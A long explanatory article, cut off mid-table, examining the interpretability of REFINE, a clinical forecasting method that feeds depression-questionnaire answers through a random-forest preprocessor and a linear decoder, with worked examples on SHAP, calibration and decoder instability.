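# Interpretable clinical prediction models with a nonlinear preprocessor and a linear decoder

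## What it means to inspect a clinical prediction model

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that uses facts about a patient to estimate that patient's health. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a guideline for reporting such models, distinguishes diagnostic models, which estimate whether a patient has a condition now, from prognostic models, which forecast a patient's later state. Doctors use these models mainly to support decisions, such as whether to order more tests or when to start a treatment. Well-known examples are the Framingham risk score for cardiovascular disease and FRAX for osteoporotic fractures. Researchers publish thousands of models a year, and they produced at least 731 studies of prediction models for covid-19 in the first twelve months of the pandemic.

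A doctor who acts on a prediction may want to know how the model reached it. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) retells the case of a model, trained on hospital records, that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. The pattern in the records was real, because hospitals had treated the asthmatic patients more aggressively. But a hospital that used the model to decide which patients could wait would have withdrawn the care that had lowered the asthmatic patients' risk. More testing on similar records would not expose the fault, since the model was right on those records. Finding it requires inspecting how the model reaches its predictions, and how much can be inspected depends on how the model is built.

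### Sixteen answers now, sixteen answers later

Depression questionnaires make a good test case. The self-report version of the Quick Inventory of Depressive Symptomatology (QIDS-SR) has 16 items, each a question or rated symptom scored from 0 to 3, with 3 the most severe. Six items cover sad mood, concentration, self-criticism, suicidal thoughts, loss of interest and energy. Four cover sleep, four cover appetite and weight, and two cover feeling slowed down or restless.

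Suppose a patient fills this in before starting an antidepressant. A prognostic model can use the 16 numbers, along with age and sex, to forecast what those numbers will be some weeks later. Strobl (2026), in *Global Interpretability via Automated Preprocessing*, set up this task with 3,697 patients who took the antidepressant citalopram in STAR*D, a large trial that followed them for up to 16 weeks. If the forecast shows mood improving by week eight but insomnia staying at 3, a psychiatrist could plan for the insomnia at the first visit.

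The questionnaire's total score doesn't show which symptoms a patient has, though a single number would be easier to forecast. *Validation of the Brazilian Portuguese version of the Quick Inventory* gives the scoring rule. Nine domains, each scored from 0 to 3, add up to a total between 0 and 27, and a total from 11 to 15 counts as moderate depression. The sleep domain takes the highest score among its four items, and the appetite and weight items and the two psychomotor items are combined the same way. A patient with 3s for sad mood, self-criticism, suicidal thoughts and concentration, and zeros elsewhere, scores 12. So does a patient with 3s for sleep, appetite, energy and restlessness. Both have moderate depression, but a doctor would watch them for different things. Domain scores lose detail too, since a 3 for sleep could mean that the patient lies awake all night or sleeps all day.

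It is less clear how often this matters in practice. *Problematic assumptions have slowed down depression research* cites a count of 1,030 different symptom profiles among 3,703 patients with major depression, the most common of which covered only 1.8% of them. Profiles vary much less in other samples. *Understanding symptom profiles of depression with the PHQ-9 in a community sample*, which used a nine-item questionnaire, reports that eight profiles accounted for 55.6% of cases and that about a quarter of the people had every symptom. Part of the difference arises because the PHQ-9 analysis allowed only 382 possible combinations. The argument for forecasting every item is that a total score discards the profile, however many profiles there are.

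### Coefficients, trees and forests

The simplest way to turn baseline answers (those from the first visit) into a forecast is a weighted sum. Here is one with invented numbers, for sad mood at week eight:

forecast = 0.2 + 0.5 × sad mood + 0.2 × low energy + 0.1 × early waking

This is a linear model, and the weights are its coefficients. The coefficient of 0.5 means that one extra point of sad mood at baseline raises the forecast by half a point for every patient, whatever their other answers are.

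Item-level attribution states how much each baseline item contributes to a forecast, and for a linear model it can be calculated by hand. Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025), in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*, give the standard rule for linear models, which is to multiply each coefficient by the patient's value minus a reference value. Suppose a reference patient has a 2 on all three items and a forecast of 1.8, and a new patient has 3 for sad mood, 2 for energy and 1 for early waking, and a forecast of 2.2. Sad mood contributes 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, energy contributes nothing, and early waking contributes 0.1 × (−1) = −0.1. The contributions add up to 0.4, the difference between the two forecasts.

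The effect of one symptom may depend on another, though. For example, early waking might matter a good deal in patients with low energy and hardly at all in anyone else. Statisticians call this an interaction. A weighted sum of the separate answers can't express it, but a decision tree can. The tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests ("is energy at 2 or above?", then "is early waking at 2 or above?") and gives a forecast at the end of each branch.

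One small tree is easy to read but usually predicts poorly, so practitioners combine many. A random forest grows hundreds of trees and averages their predictions. Each tree is grown on a random resample of the patients, and each question in it is chosen from a random subset of the inputs. Boosting grows the trees one after another, fitting each new tree to the remaining errors of the earlier ones. These combinations get large. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) includes an example with 2,000 boosted trees that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

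Anyone with the file can print every question and threshold in such a model. But sad mood appears in hundreds of places, each time after different questions about other items, so the effect of an extra point of sad mood depends on the rest of the questionnaire and can't be given as a single number. Collins and colleagues note that models of this sort typically yield no simple equation, and that sometimes even the list of predictors in use is unclear.

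### Explaining one forecast and explaining the model

A global explanation, such as the 0.5 above, holds for every patient, while a local explanation is computed for a single patient. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction between coefficients that all cases share and coefficients specific to each case.

Forests and boosted trees are usually explained by post hoc attribution, which is computed after training because the model's own workings are not readable. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP, the best-known method, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They based it on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who cooperated to earn it. SHAP treats the inputs as the players and the difference between a patient's forecast and the average forecast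 as the payoff.

*Evidence Based Gait Analysis Interpretation Tools (EB-GAIT)* includes a worked example from a clinic that treats walking problems. On average, 15% of limbs receive a certain muscle transfer operation. For patient X, the knee's range of motion has a Shapley value of −11 percentage points and age has a value of +6, so the model's probability of the operation for this patient is 15 − 11 + 6 = 10%.

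Where would the −11 come from? The intermediate figures below are made up to fit the case. Start from 15% and bring in the knee first: the probability falls to 6%, a change of −9. Then bring in age, and it rises to 10%, a change of +4. Now reverse the order. Age first lifts the probability to 23%, a change of +8, and the knee then pulls it down to 10%, a change of −13. The Shapley value is the average over the two orders, which gives −11 for the knee and +6 for age. With more inputs the principle is the same, and *Gaining Brain Insights by Tapping into the Black Box* states it in general form:

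$$\varphi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[\nu(S\cup\{i\})-\nu(S)\big]$$

Here N is the set of all M inputs, ν(S) is the combined contribution of the inputs in S, and the fraction weights each subset by how often it comes up across all orderings of the inputs. The sum has 2^(M−1) terms for each input, or 131,072 with 16 items plus age and sex, so practical software uses shortcuts.

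The knee's effect was −9 when age was left out and −13 when it was included, but the final explanation shows only the average, −11. Butler and colleagues make the general point that nobody can detect an interaction from the attributions alone. The value is also local, so another patient with an identical knee and a different age could get a quite different one.

This becomes cumbersome when the forecast is a whole questionnaire. With 18 inputs and 16 forecast items, each patient has a different set of 288 SHAP values for each follow-up date. Investigators often average the absolute values over all patients to get a global summary. Strobl calls this a heuristic that may hide clinically meaningful differences between patients. Taking absolute values also discards the sign, so a reader can't tell whether an input pushed forecasts up or down.

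An explanation may also fail to match what the model computes. Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence*, call this match faithfulness. They distinguish it from plausibility, which is how well the explanation fits the user's own understanding of the model, so an explanation can be convincing but wrong. They note that Lundberg and Lee did not measure SHAP's faithfulness directly but proved that only SHAP satisfies three desirable properties. They have no doubts about the faithfulness of linear regression if the inputs share a common scale, but they doubt that every non-expert will find the coefficients easy to follow. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin wants interpretable models to replace explained black boxes wherever the stakes are high, while Marzyeh Ghassemi, who works on machine learning in health care, trusts thorough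 validation more than explanations.

### Three senses of transparency

Lipton's paper is largely an argument against the natural conclusion that linear models are open to inspection and forests are not. Lipton argues that "interpretable" has no agreed meaning and that anyone who uses the word should say which property they mean. Lipton offers three such properties for transparency, which is an understanding of how the model works.

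*Simulatability* means that a person can take the inputs and parameters and work through the whole calculation in reasonable time. The three-item formula above easily meets this standard. A linear model that forecasts all 16 items from all 16 items has 256 coefficients for each follow-up date, which would take an afternoon to work through by hand, and a linear model with thousands of inputs is not simulatable. Lipton therefore argues that linear models are not inherently simulatable, and that a compact neural network could be easier to simulate than a large linear model.

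*Decomposability* means that each part of the model, including every input and parameter, has an intuitive explanation. One such part is "patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150." Another is a coefficient that describes the strength of association between a named symptom and the outcome.

*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear regression arrives at a unique solution, but they had no such guarantee for deep neural networks when Lipton wrote.

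*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts its models by these three properties. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) also adopted them but nested them, so that any simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. That nesting looks doubtful on Lipton's definitions, because a person can compute 0.5 × A + 0.2 × B by hand without knowing what A and B measure.

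This possibility underlies the warning in Lipton's paper that matters most for clinical models with a learned first step. Decomposability requires inputs that a person can interpret one by one, which Lipton says disqualifies some models with "highly engineered or anonymous features". Linear models often need such features to match the accuracy of neural networks, which can work on nearly raw data. The linear model's coefficients then apply to the heavily transformed quantities. Rizzo and colleagues see a mild form of this in the logarithms that biomedical researchers routinely apply to laboratory values, which can improve the fit but make the model somewhat harder to interpret.

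Coefficients also depend on which other features the model includes. In Lipton's example, the association between flu vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model includes indicators of old age, infancy or immune deficiency. Each version of the model is readable, but a reader who took the vaccine coefficient for the effect of the vaccine would draw opposite conclusions from them.

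### Why anyone would clean the answers first

The 16 answers are noisy, so fitting a linear model to them directly has a drawback, though it is the obvious response to that warning.

Strobl lists several sources of noise unrelated to the illness: a different rater, a different setting, a family member in the room during the interview. Raters matter for scales that a clinician fills in. *The Hamilton Depression Rating Scale*, a review of the most widely used of these, found that the total was mostly reliable but that scores on many single items agreed poorly between raters and from one occasion to the next. This makes single items harder to forecast, since errors that partly cancel in the total remain in the items.

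The QIDS-SR has no rater, but some of its items contain two questions. Item 10 covers both concentration and decision-making, so a patient could answer about one in March and the other in April. Memory and the mood of the day also affect the answers. *Tinnitus Measured in Everyday Life* describes a study by Ben-Zeev and Young in which depressed inpatients rated 7 of 13 symptoms as worse in retrospect than they had in the moment. A pilot with 18 older adults, *Recall bias affects pain and depression assessment in multimorbidity*, found a small shift in the same direction.

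Weiss, Erritzoe and colleagues (2023), in *A critical evaluation of QIDS-SR-16*, found only three studies that had given the QIDS-SR to the same people twice, about two weeks apart. Reliability ranged from 0.49 to 0.77, where 1 is perfect. Weiss and colleagues have a stake in this result because the scale was the primary outcome of their own psilocybin trial. The scale showed no advantage for psilocybin, while 14 of the 16 main efficacy measures did. *Charting the course of depression care* pooled eight studies of the PHQ-9 and found a reliability of 0.82. Some of the shortfall from 1 must be real change, since two weeks is long enough for a depressed person to get better or worse.

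Noise in the inputs makes a linear model's coefficients less accurate, as well as its forecasts. If half of the variance in an item is random measurement error, a regression on that item alone will give roughly half the true slope. With 16 correlated items, the missing weight can shift to the items correlated with the noisy one. So the coefficients of a linear model fitted to raw answers are easy to read, but they partly reflect measurement error.

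Other fields deal with this by cleaning the data before fitting a model. Brain-imaging researchers remove the skull from a scan and smooth the signal across neighbouring points, then fit a linear model and read its coefficients. Strobl proposes the same two steps for questionnaires. His method, REFINE, learns the cleaning step from patients' later answers. A preprocessor, here a random forest, takes the 16 baseline items with age and sex and returns 16 stabilised items. Each stabilised item estimates the part of a baseline score that persists to follow-up. A linear decoder, a matrix of coefficients, then turns the stabilised items into the forecast. Only the preprocessor is nonlinear, and the decoder's coefficients are the same for every patient.

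A clinician who can read the decoder but not the preprocessor can inspect the coefficients, but what they mean depends on how the preprocessor changes the inputs. By Lipton's standard, a stabilised item is a heavily engineered input, since a forest computes it from 18 other numbers. Strobl argues that stabilised sad mood still means sad mood because the method ties each output to its original item. If so, the decoder remains decomposable and a psychiatrist can dispute its coefficients. But if stabilised sad mood also reflects answers about sleep, its coefficient applies to an unnamed mixture. An error like the one about asthma might show up as an odd coefficient if it were in the decoder, but reading the coefficients would not reveal it if it were in the forest.

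## How the nonlinear preprocessor and the linear decoder are trained

Brain-imaging researchers know in advance some of what preprocessing should remove, such as the skull. Psychiatrists have no such rule for questionnaires, so REFINE has to learn one from data. Strobl requires the preprocessor to keep the part of the answers that is reproducible over time and to preserve each item's meaning, so that the output for sad mood still represents sad mood.

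Either requirement is easy to meet alone. A preprocessor that returned the raw answers unchanged would keep every item's meaning but remove no noise. An earlier algorithm, SCORE, instead combines questionnaire items into severity scores that are as predictable as possible over time. *Predicting the Predictable in the Psychiatric High Risk* (Strobl, 2025) applied it to people at high risk of psychosis and obtained scores for social difficulties and for a mixture of stress and paranoia. Such scores are reproducible by design, but a psychiatrist can't use them to forecast a single symptom.

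A symptom can also be real without being reproducible. Suppose a patient scores 3 for insomnia in March and 0 in May. The 3 may reflect one bad night, or the patient may have slept terribly for months until citalopram helped. REFINE treats the two cases alike because in both, the later answers don't match the March score. This is sensible for forecasting, but it means that a low stabilised score for insomnia is not evidence that the patient was sleeping well.

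### The five steps

Training requires patients who filled in the questionnaire at baseline and again later, say at week six. X₀ is a patient's row of 16 baseline answers, Xₜ is the row of 16 later answers, and Z is the patient's age and sex. All answers are deviations from the average, so the formulas need no constant term.

1. Regress the baseline items on the follow-up items. The result is B, a 16 × 16 matrix. Each column of B holds the weights that best rebuild one baseline item from all 16 later answers.
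2. Multiply each patient's later answers by B. The product XₜB is the proxy, a version of the baseline questionnaire that contains only what the later answers can account for.
3. Invert B. The inverse matrix, B⁻¹, is the linear decoder.
4. Train a random forest to predict the proxy from the baseline answers, age and sex. This forest is the preprocessor.
5. For a new patient, run the baseline answers, age and sex through the forest to get 16 stabilised items, then multiply them by the decoder to get the forecast.

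Although the method is for forecasting, its first step works backwards in time, reconstructing the baseline answers from later ones. This separates the information in the baseline answers that later answers also contain from the information they don't. If a relative in the room made the patient play down suicidal thoughts at the first visit, the week-six answers won't help reconstruct that distortion, so the proxy leaves it out.

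The same step is meant to preserve the items' meaning. Least squares fits each column of B separately, so the proxy for sad mood is the weighted sum of the later answers that comes closest to baseline sad mood. It might be 0.4 times later sad mood plus 0.1 times later loss of interest, with small weights on everything else (these numbers are invented). Strobl considers the other items' contribution an advantage, since related symptoms help to estimate a noisy one.

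Training requires the later answers because the proxy is computed from them. A new patient at a first visit has no later answers, so the forest estimates the proxy from what is available that day. Any prognostic model learns from the outcomes of past patients, but in REFINE the outcomes also determine what counts as a clean baseline score.

A clinic that wants forecasts for several dates has to repeat the procedure for each one. Each date has its own B, forest and decoder, so a patient's stabilised sad mood can differ between the week-two and week-twelve forecasts.

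### One item in numbers

As a simple example, suppose the scores on a single item are standardised at each visit, so that 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. Suppose also that scores at the two visits are linearly related, with a correlation of 0.5.

Regressing the baseline score on the later score gives a slope of 0.5, so B = 0.5 and the decoder is 1/0.5 = 2. The proxy is half of the later score, and the preprocessor has to predict it from the baseline score. The later score is on average 0.5 times the baseline score, so the proxy is on average 0.25 times the baseline score. A patient who starts at +2 therefore gets a stabilised score of 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 and a forecast of 2 × 0.5 = 1.0.

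An ordinary regression of the later score on the baseline score would also give 0.5 × 2 = 1.0. REFINE reaches the same number by shrinking the score twice, once for the step forward in time and once for the step back, then undoing one shrinkage. With a correlation of r, the stabilised score is r² times the raw score, the decoder is 1/r, and the forecast is r times the raw score. The decoder's 2 multiplies the stabilised score, which has already been shrunk, so it doesn't mean that the symptom will double.

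The forest matters when the relationship isn't linear. For example, two patients might both start at +2 for sad mood, but one also reports low energy, poor concentration and loss of interest, while the other reports nothing else. The forest might return a stabilised score of 0.8 for the first patient and 0.2 for the second. The same decoder would turn these scores into forecasts of 1.6 and 0.4, so the difference between the forecasts comes entirely from the preprocessor.

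### Why the product is the best possible forecast

The ideal forecast for a patient is the average of the later answers among all patients with the same baseline answers, age and sex, written E(Xₜ | X₀, Z). No other forecast from the same information has a smaller average squared error, and Strobl calls a model that produces this forecast Bayes-optimal. With 16 items and four possible answers each, there are about 4.3 billion different ways to fill in the questionnaire, too many to tabulate an average for each. A forest approximates the average by pooling similar patients.

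With unlimited data, the preprocessor would learn the average of the proxy for each kind of patient. B is a fixed matrix, so the average of XₜB is the average of Xₜ multiplied by B:

$$h(X_0,Z)=E(X_tB\mid X_0,Z)=E(X_t\mid X_0,Z)\,B$$

The decoder then multiplies by the inverse, and B cancels:

$$h(X_0,Z)\,B^{-1}=E(X_t\mid X_0,Z)\,B\,B^{-1}=E(X_t\mid X_0,Z)$$

Strobl concludes from this that REFINE avoids an inherent trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. The algebra is right, but it requires only that B has an inverse, and it would also hold if B were a matrix of random numbers. A forest trained directly on the later answers, with no decoder, would have the same target. The linear decoder places no restriction on the forecast, so it does not reduce accuracy. The preprocessor can still use any interaction between symptoms that a forest could find.

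### Many ways to split one forecast

If B can be almost anything, the two stages can split the computation in almost any way. Suppose the best forecast for a patient is 1.0 for sad mood and 0.4 for insomnia. A preprocessor could output their sum, 1.4, and their difference, 0.6. The decoder could then recover sad mood as half the sum plus half the difference, and insomnia as half the sum minus half the difference. The forecasts are unchanged and the decoder is still linear, but neither intermediate feature corresponds to a single item.

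Strobl proves the general version as Theorem 1. Let m stand for the best forecast, g for the preprocessor and β for the decoder. If m varies in all 16 directions (no item's forecast is a fixed combination of the others), then g and β together reproduce m exactly when Bβ is invertible and

$$g=m\,(B\beta)^{-1}B$$

Since B is invertible, the right-hand side simplifies to mβ⁻¹, which does not depend on B. Any invertible matrix can therefore serve as the decoder, because some preprocessor will compensate for the choice.

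Strobl singles out one pair by adding an anchoring condition, Bβ = I, where I is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere). The decoder must then be B⁻¹, and the preprocessor must be the h derived above. Equivalently, the decoder would return a patient's actual later answers exactly if it were given the true proxy computed from them.

The anchoring is a convention that patient data could not confirm or refute, because every alternative makes the same forecasts. One alternative is to make the decoder the identity matrix, with a 1 for each item on itself and a 0 everywhere else. The preprocessor would then output the finished forecast. The decoder would be linear and easy to read, but it would contain no information about depression.

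Strobl makes this choice for interpretability, which is a fair reason. He wants to call the intermediate features "preprocessed items", and under the anchoring each of them estimates a least-squares reconstruction of one baseline item. With the identity matrix as decoder, the feature for sad mood would predict the patient's future mood, whereas REFINE's feature is at least meant to describe the patient's mood at baseline. Strobl describes REFINE as uniquely identified among models with this two-stage form, but the uniqueness comes from the anchoring and from the choice to estimate B by least squares. He notes that his results allow other linear operators in place of B, including regularised ones, which limit the size of the weights.

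In the one-item example, if an analyst chose a more cautious B of 0.4, the proxy would be 0.4 times the later score. The patient at +2 would then have a stabilised score of 0.4, the decoder would be 1/0.4 = 2.5, and the forecast would still be 1.0.

### Inverting B or refitting the decoder

A more obvious way for REFINE to obtain its decoder would have been to regress the later answers on the trained forest's outputs and use those coefficients. With unlimited data, this gives the same decoder as inverting B.

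With a real sample it doesn't, because errors in the forest's outputs distort the coefficients just as noisy raw answers would. Inverting B avoids this source of error because the regression that produces B doesn't use the forest.

Lemma 3 in Strobl's paper bounds the errors of the two decoders. Let n be the number of patients with follow-up data and a the typical size of the forest's error. The inverted decoder's error shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. The corresponding bound for the refitted decoder is 1/√n plus a, and a often shrinks more slowly than 1/√n. For example, if a shrank with the fourth root of n, going from 100 patients to 10,000 would cut it by a factor of about 3.2, while an error that shrinks with the square root would fall by a factor of 10.

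Both results are upper bounds, so the lemma doesn't prove that refitting is worse in any particular sample. Strobl also tested the refitted version, and inversion mostly performed better. The lemma's advantage applies only to the coefficients. Theorem 4 in the same paper covers the complete forecast, and its bound includes the forest's error, so the guarantee for the forecasts still has the forest's slower rate even when B is inverted.

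The rate also hides a constant that matters a good deal. For a single item, the error in the decoder is

$$\frac{1}{\hat B}-\frac{1}{B}=\frac{B-\hat B}{\hat B\,B}$$

where B̂ is the estimate from the sample. When B is 0.5, a small error in the estimate becomes about four times as large in the decoder. When B is 0.1, it becomes about a hundred times as large. Both cases satisfy the lemma, and both errors shrink with √n, but the second needs several hundred times as many patients to reach the same precision.

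### An old dispute about dividing by a slope

Statisticians have debated this kind of inversion, which they call calibration, since the 1960s. *The Prediction Properties of Inverse and Reverse Regression*, by Parker, Vining and colleagues, gives an example from NASA's research aircraft. A sensor turns the angle of a control surface into an electrical signal. Engineers set the angle precisely in the laboratory and record the signal, but in flight they have only the signal and must estimate the angle from it.

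One method is to fit the signal as a linear function of the angle and then solve for the angle, which means dividing by the estimated slope. Another is to regress the angle on the signal, which avoids the division. The names for these methods vary. Parker and colleagues call the first "inverse regression" and the second "reverse regression", while the dissertation *A comparison of the classical and inverse methods of calibration in regression* (1969) calls the first "classical" and the second "inverse". We call the first fit-then-invert and the second direct regression. REFINE gets its decoder by fit-then-invert, with the later answers in place of the angle and the baseline answers in place of the signal.

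In 1967 R. G. Krutchkoff compared direct regression with fit-then-invert by simulation and recommended direct regression because its mean squared error was smaller. E. J. Williams replied in 1969 that the comparison was meaningless. If the estimated slope follows a normal distribution, it can be arbitrarily close to zero, so its reciprocal has infinite variance and fit-then-invert always has the larger mean squared error. Joseph Berkson and Max Halperin showed that in large samples direct regression has the smaller error only when the true value is near the average of the calibration values. *On the Choice of Regression in Linear Calibration* (1970) found by a theoretical argument that Krutchkoff's conclusion holds only for small samples.

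The dispute was never fully settled. Centner, Massart and de Jong (1998), in *Inverse calibration predicts better than classical calibration*, favored direct regression for chemical measurements and found that its advantage grows as the measurements get less precise. Parker and colleagues think that Williams's infinite variance doesn't matter for a good instrument. If the slope is 1 and its standard deviation is 0.01, zero is a hundred standard deviations away, so the estimated slope will effectively never reach it.

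They also simulated instruments with low and high noise. With a true slope of 1, six calibration points between −1 and 1, and a noise level of 0.1, the two methods gave prediction intervals of almost the same width, about 0.6. At a noise level of 0.5, the intervals at one end of the range averaged 6.5 for fit-then-invert and 2.9 for direct regression. The widths also varied far more between simulated experiments for fit-then-invert, with a variance of about 10,000, compared with 1.4 for direct regression.

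The outcome depends on how many standard errors separate the slope from zero. In that simulation, it was 20 at the lower noise level and 4 at the higher one. For a standardised questionnaire item with a correlation of 0.5 between visits, it is about 10 with 300 patients and over 30 with 3,000, so either sample is large enough for a single item like that. With 300 patients, a 95% interval for B runs from about 0.40 to 0.60, which puts the decoder between about 1.7 and 2.5.

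For a weak item, with a correlation of 0.1 and 300 patients, the interval for B runs from about −0.013 to 0.213. The data are then compatible with any decoder coefficient above about 4.7 or below roughly −75, so nobody could learn anything useful from the coefficient, including its sign. Parker and colleagues mention this split into two unbounded ranges as a known hazard of fit-then-invert.

REFINE applies its decoder to the stabilised score, which the preprocessor has already shrunk, whereas an engineer calibrating an instrument divides the raw reading by the slope. Dividing the raw score of the patient at +2 by the slope would give a forecast of 2/0.5 = +4, twice as extreme as the score at the first visit. Over many patients, this method would have a mean squared error of 3, compared with 1 for forecasting the average for everyone and 0.75 for direct regression. Because REFINE uses the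 shrunken score, its forecast for this patient is a sensible 1.0.

The forecasts are also protected against errors in estimating B. The forest is trained to predict the later score multiplied by B̂, and the decoder divides by the same B̂. If B̂ is too small by chance, the stabilised score is too small by the same factor and the decoder is too large. The one-item forecast therefore stays at 1.0 whether the sample gives a B̂ of 0.4 or 0.6, while the decoder changes from 2.5 to 1.7. Because the decoder can be unstable even when the forecasts are steady, checking forecast accuracy would not reveal the instability.

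### When no single slope looks weak

With 16 items, B can be ill-conditioned, meaning close to having no inverse, even if none of its entries is near zero. For example, sad mood and loss of interest tend to rise and fall together. If the best reconstruction of each baseline item puts a weight of 0.30 on its own later score and 0.25 on the other item's, the inverse of the resulting 2×2 matrix has 10.9 on the diagonal and −9.1 off it. If another sample gave 0.28 instead of 0.25, the entries would be 25.9 and −24.1.

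The cause is again a weak slope, this time for the difference between the items. When a patient's later scores for mood and interest differ by one point, the reconstructed baseline scores differ by only 0.30 − 0.25 = 0.05. The decoder has to divide by that 0.05, and a change of 0.03 in one estimated weight can reduce it to 0.02. Depression questionnaires contain many pairs of items that overlap like this, so the problem probably comes up in some cases.

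It may also harm the forecasts, depending on how the forest is built. A forest's output is a weighted average of the training patients' proxies. If the same trees predict all 16 outputs, the weights are the same for every item and B̂ cancels as it does for one item, except that it still influences how the trees split the patients. If each item has its own trees, the errors differ between items, and the decoder multiplies them by its coefficients. With a coefficient of 10.9, an error of 0.05 in one stabilised item would shift a forecast by more than half a unit.

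Strobl lists the problem among REFINE's limitations. The method inverts B separately for each follow-up date, which he says supports unbiased estimation but may increase the variance when B is ill-conditioned or some dates have few patients. The estimates are still slightly biased, because the reciprocal of an unbiased estimate is generally biased. If B̂ is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6, it averages 0.5, but the decoder averages 2.08 instead of 2. He suggests pulling the decoders for different dates towards a common one, or using a regularised B. Either would probably make the coefficients less variable. A regularised B would also change what they estimate, as in the example with 0.4, so an analyst would have to report the amount of regularisation along with the coefficients.

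### Patients who do not come back

REFINE trains on patients who answered at both dates, but many patients miss visits or leave. Strobl assumes that the later answers are missing at random. For this forecast, that has to mean that among patients with the same baseline answers, age and sex, those who don't return would have given the same later answers, on average, as those who do. Severely ill patients may drop out more often without breaking this assumption, as long as their baseline answers show that they are severely ill.

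A forest trained on the STAR*D patients who stayed on citalopram would probably be too optimistic about week twelve. *Inverse‐Intensity‐Weighted Generalized Estimating Equations With Irregularly Measured Longitudinal Data and Informative Dropout* explains that the trial protocol recommended visits at weeks 2, 4, 6, 9 and 12, but advised patients to move to the next treatment early if citalopram wasn't working or the side effects were intolerable. If two patients have identical baseline data, but one improves and stays while the other has not improved by week six and switches treatment, only the first contributes answers at week twelve.

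*Omitting patients with no follow-up leads to bias* uses the same phase of the trial to show the effect of dropping patients who never returned, but for a different method, which estimates the average symptom score over time. The paper models the timing of visits from baseline characteristics and the most recent symptom score, and uses the result to reweight the data. REFINE's five steps do not include this weighting, although an analyst could add it to both the regression and the forest.

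Dropout can change the decoder even when the assumption holds. In the earlier example of a single item with a correlation of 0.5, dropout could halve the variance of the baseline score among returning patients if those with very high or very low scores tend not to return. The regression of later scores on baseline scores would be unaffected, and a patient at +2 would still get a forecast of 1.0. But the slope of the backward regression that produces B would fall from 0.5 to 0.29, and the decoder would rise from 2 to 3.5. Two clinics whose patients respond to treatment in the same way could therefore publish decoders this different because different patients returned.

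## What the decoder's coefficients say about a patient's answers

A psychiatrist who wants to inspect REFINE would start with its coefficient matrix, which Strobl calls the "primary interpretive object". The training steps don't support reading a coefficient as the amount that, for example, an extra point of low energy at the first visit changes a patient's week-eight forecast for sad mood, though that is the natural reading. Strobl's paper doesn't work through the reasons, but a little algebra and some small invented examples are enough to derive them from the algorithm.

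### The decoder ignores the forest

REFINE computes the decoder before it trains the forest, using only the patients' answers at baseline and follow-up. The decoder therefore doesn't depend on age, sex or anything the forest learns.

Three analysts with the same STAR\*D data would get identical decoders even if one trained the forest as Strobl describes, another used a neural network instead, and the third, through a coding mistake, trained the forest on age and sex alone, leaving out all 16 answers. Their forecasts, however, would differ a great deal.

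In one experiment, Strobl tested whether the nonlinear stage was necessary by replacing it with least squares, which turns the whole model into an ordinary linear regression. That version has the same decoder matrix as the full model, so the decoder can't show a reader whether the model contains any interactions.

The decoder's coefficients would help even less with the pneumonia model from Lipton's paper. Asthma is a fact about the patient rather than a symptom scored at every visit, so in REFINE it would be an extra input to the forest, like age and sex. The decoder has a row for each questionnaire item but none for asthma. If the forest had learned that asthmatic patients do well, a doctor could not discover this from the coefficients.

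Some errors would show up in the decoder's coefficients. Suppose clinics gave patients with severe insomnia enough extra help that they later slept better than everyone else. Baseline and later insomnia would then be negatively correlated, and if insomnia were the only item, its coefficient would also be negative, which a psychiatrist would rightly question. But the coefficients only reveal errors that affect the overall linear relationship between answers at the two visits. If the extra help went only to patients with both insomnia and suicidal thoughts, most of its effect could end up in the forest.

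Inversion keeps the forest's errors out of the decoder's coefficients, so the coefficients can't be used to detect those errors. The refitted decoder that Strobl also tested carries some information about the forest. For example, if a single item has a correlation of 0.5 between visits and a badly trained forest returns half the score it should, the inverted decoder's coefficient stays at 2, and a patient who starts at +2 gets a forecast of 0.5 instead of 1.0. The refitted coefficient would be 4, which corrects the forecast and might also make someone suspicious of the forest.

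### Any model could have this decoder

The decoder is independent of the whole forecasting method, not only of the choice of forest, because B cancels out of any forecast just as it does out of the best possible one. If we multiply the 16 forecasts that some model makes for a patient by B, call the result "stabilised items", and multiply that by the inverse of B, we get the original forecasts back. They could come from 2,000 boosted trees or from a psychiatrist's guesses, and either could be published with exactly the decoder that REFINE would produce for the same patients.

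REFINE's linear step undoes a step that training built into the first stage, and the forest alone predicts which patients will improve. REFINE does not, however, literally train a finished forecasting model and then disguise it. Strobl cites the cancellation as reassurance that estimating B only from returning patients does not harm the forecasts.

With a real forest, the cancellation is exact only if the same trees predict all 16 items, so that each similar training patient has the same weight for every item. Suppose three such patients have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their week-eight scores for sad mood were 1, 0 and 2. REFINE multiplies each patient's week-eight answers by B, takes the weighted average of the results, and multiplies it by the inverse of B. The forecast for sad mood is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.9. Averaging the three scores directly with the same weights gives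 the same number without a decoder.

If each item has its own forest, the cancellation is only approximate. The forecast could then fall outside the questionnaire's 0-to-3 range, which can't happen when the forecast is a weighted average of real answers.

Strobl's paper doesn't make clear which version he used. It describes a "nonlinear multivariate learner" and a random forest whose training time grows in proportion to the number of items, and both fit either version. Anyone who publishes such a model should state which version it uses, because that determines whether the decoder affects the forecasts once the trees are grown.

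### Unstable items get the largest coefficients

People who read a table of coefficients usually look for the big ones. In REFINE this can be exactly the wrong thing to do.

Since the decoder for a single standardised item is 1/r, where r is the correlation between visits, the coefficient gets larger as the baseline answer reveals less about the later one. Here are the figures for a patient who starts two standard deviations above average, assuming that the relationship is linear and the forest has learned it perfectly:

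| Correlation between visits | Stabilised score | Decoder coefficient | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.28 | 1.25 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 2 | 1.0 |
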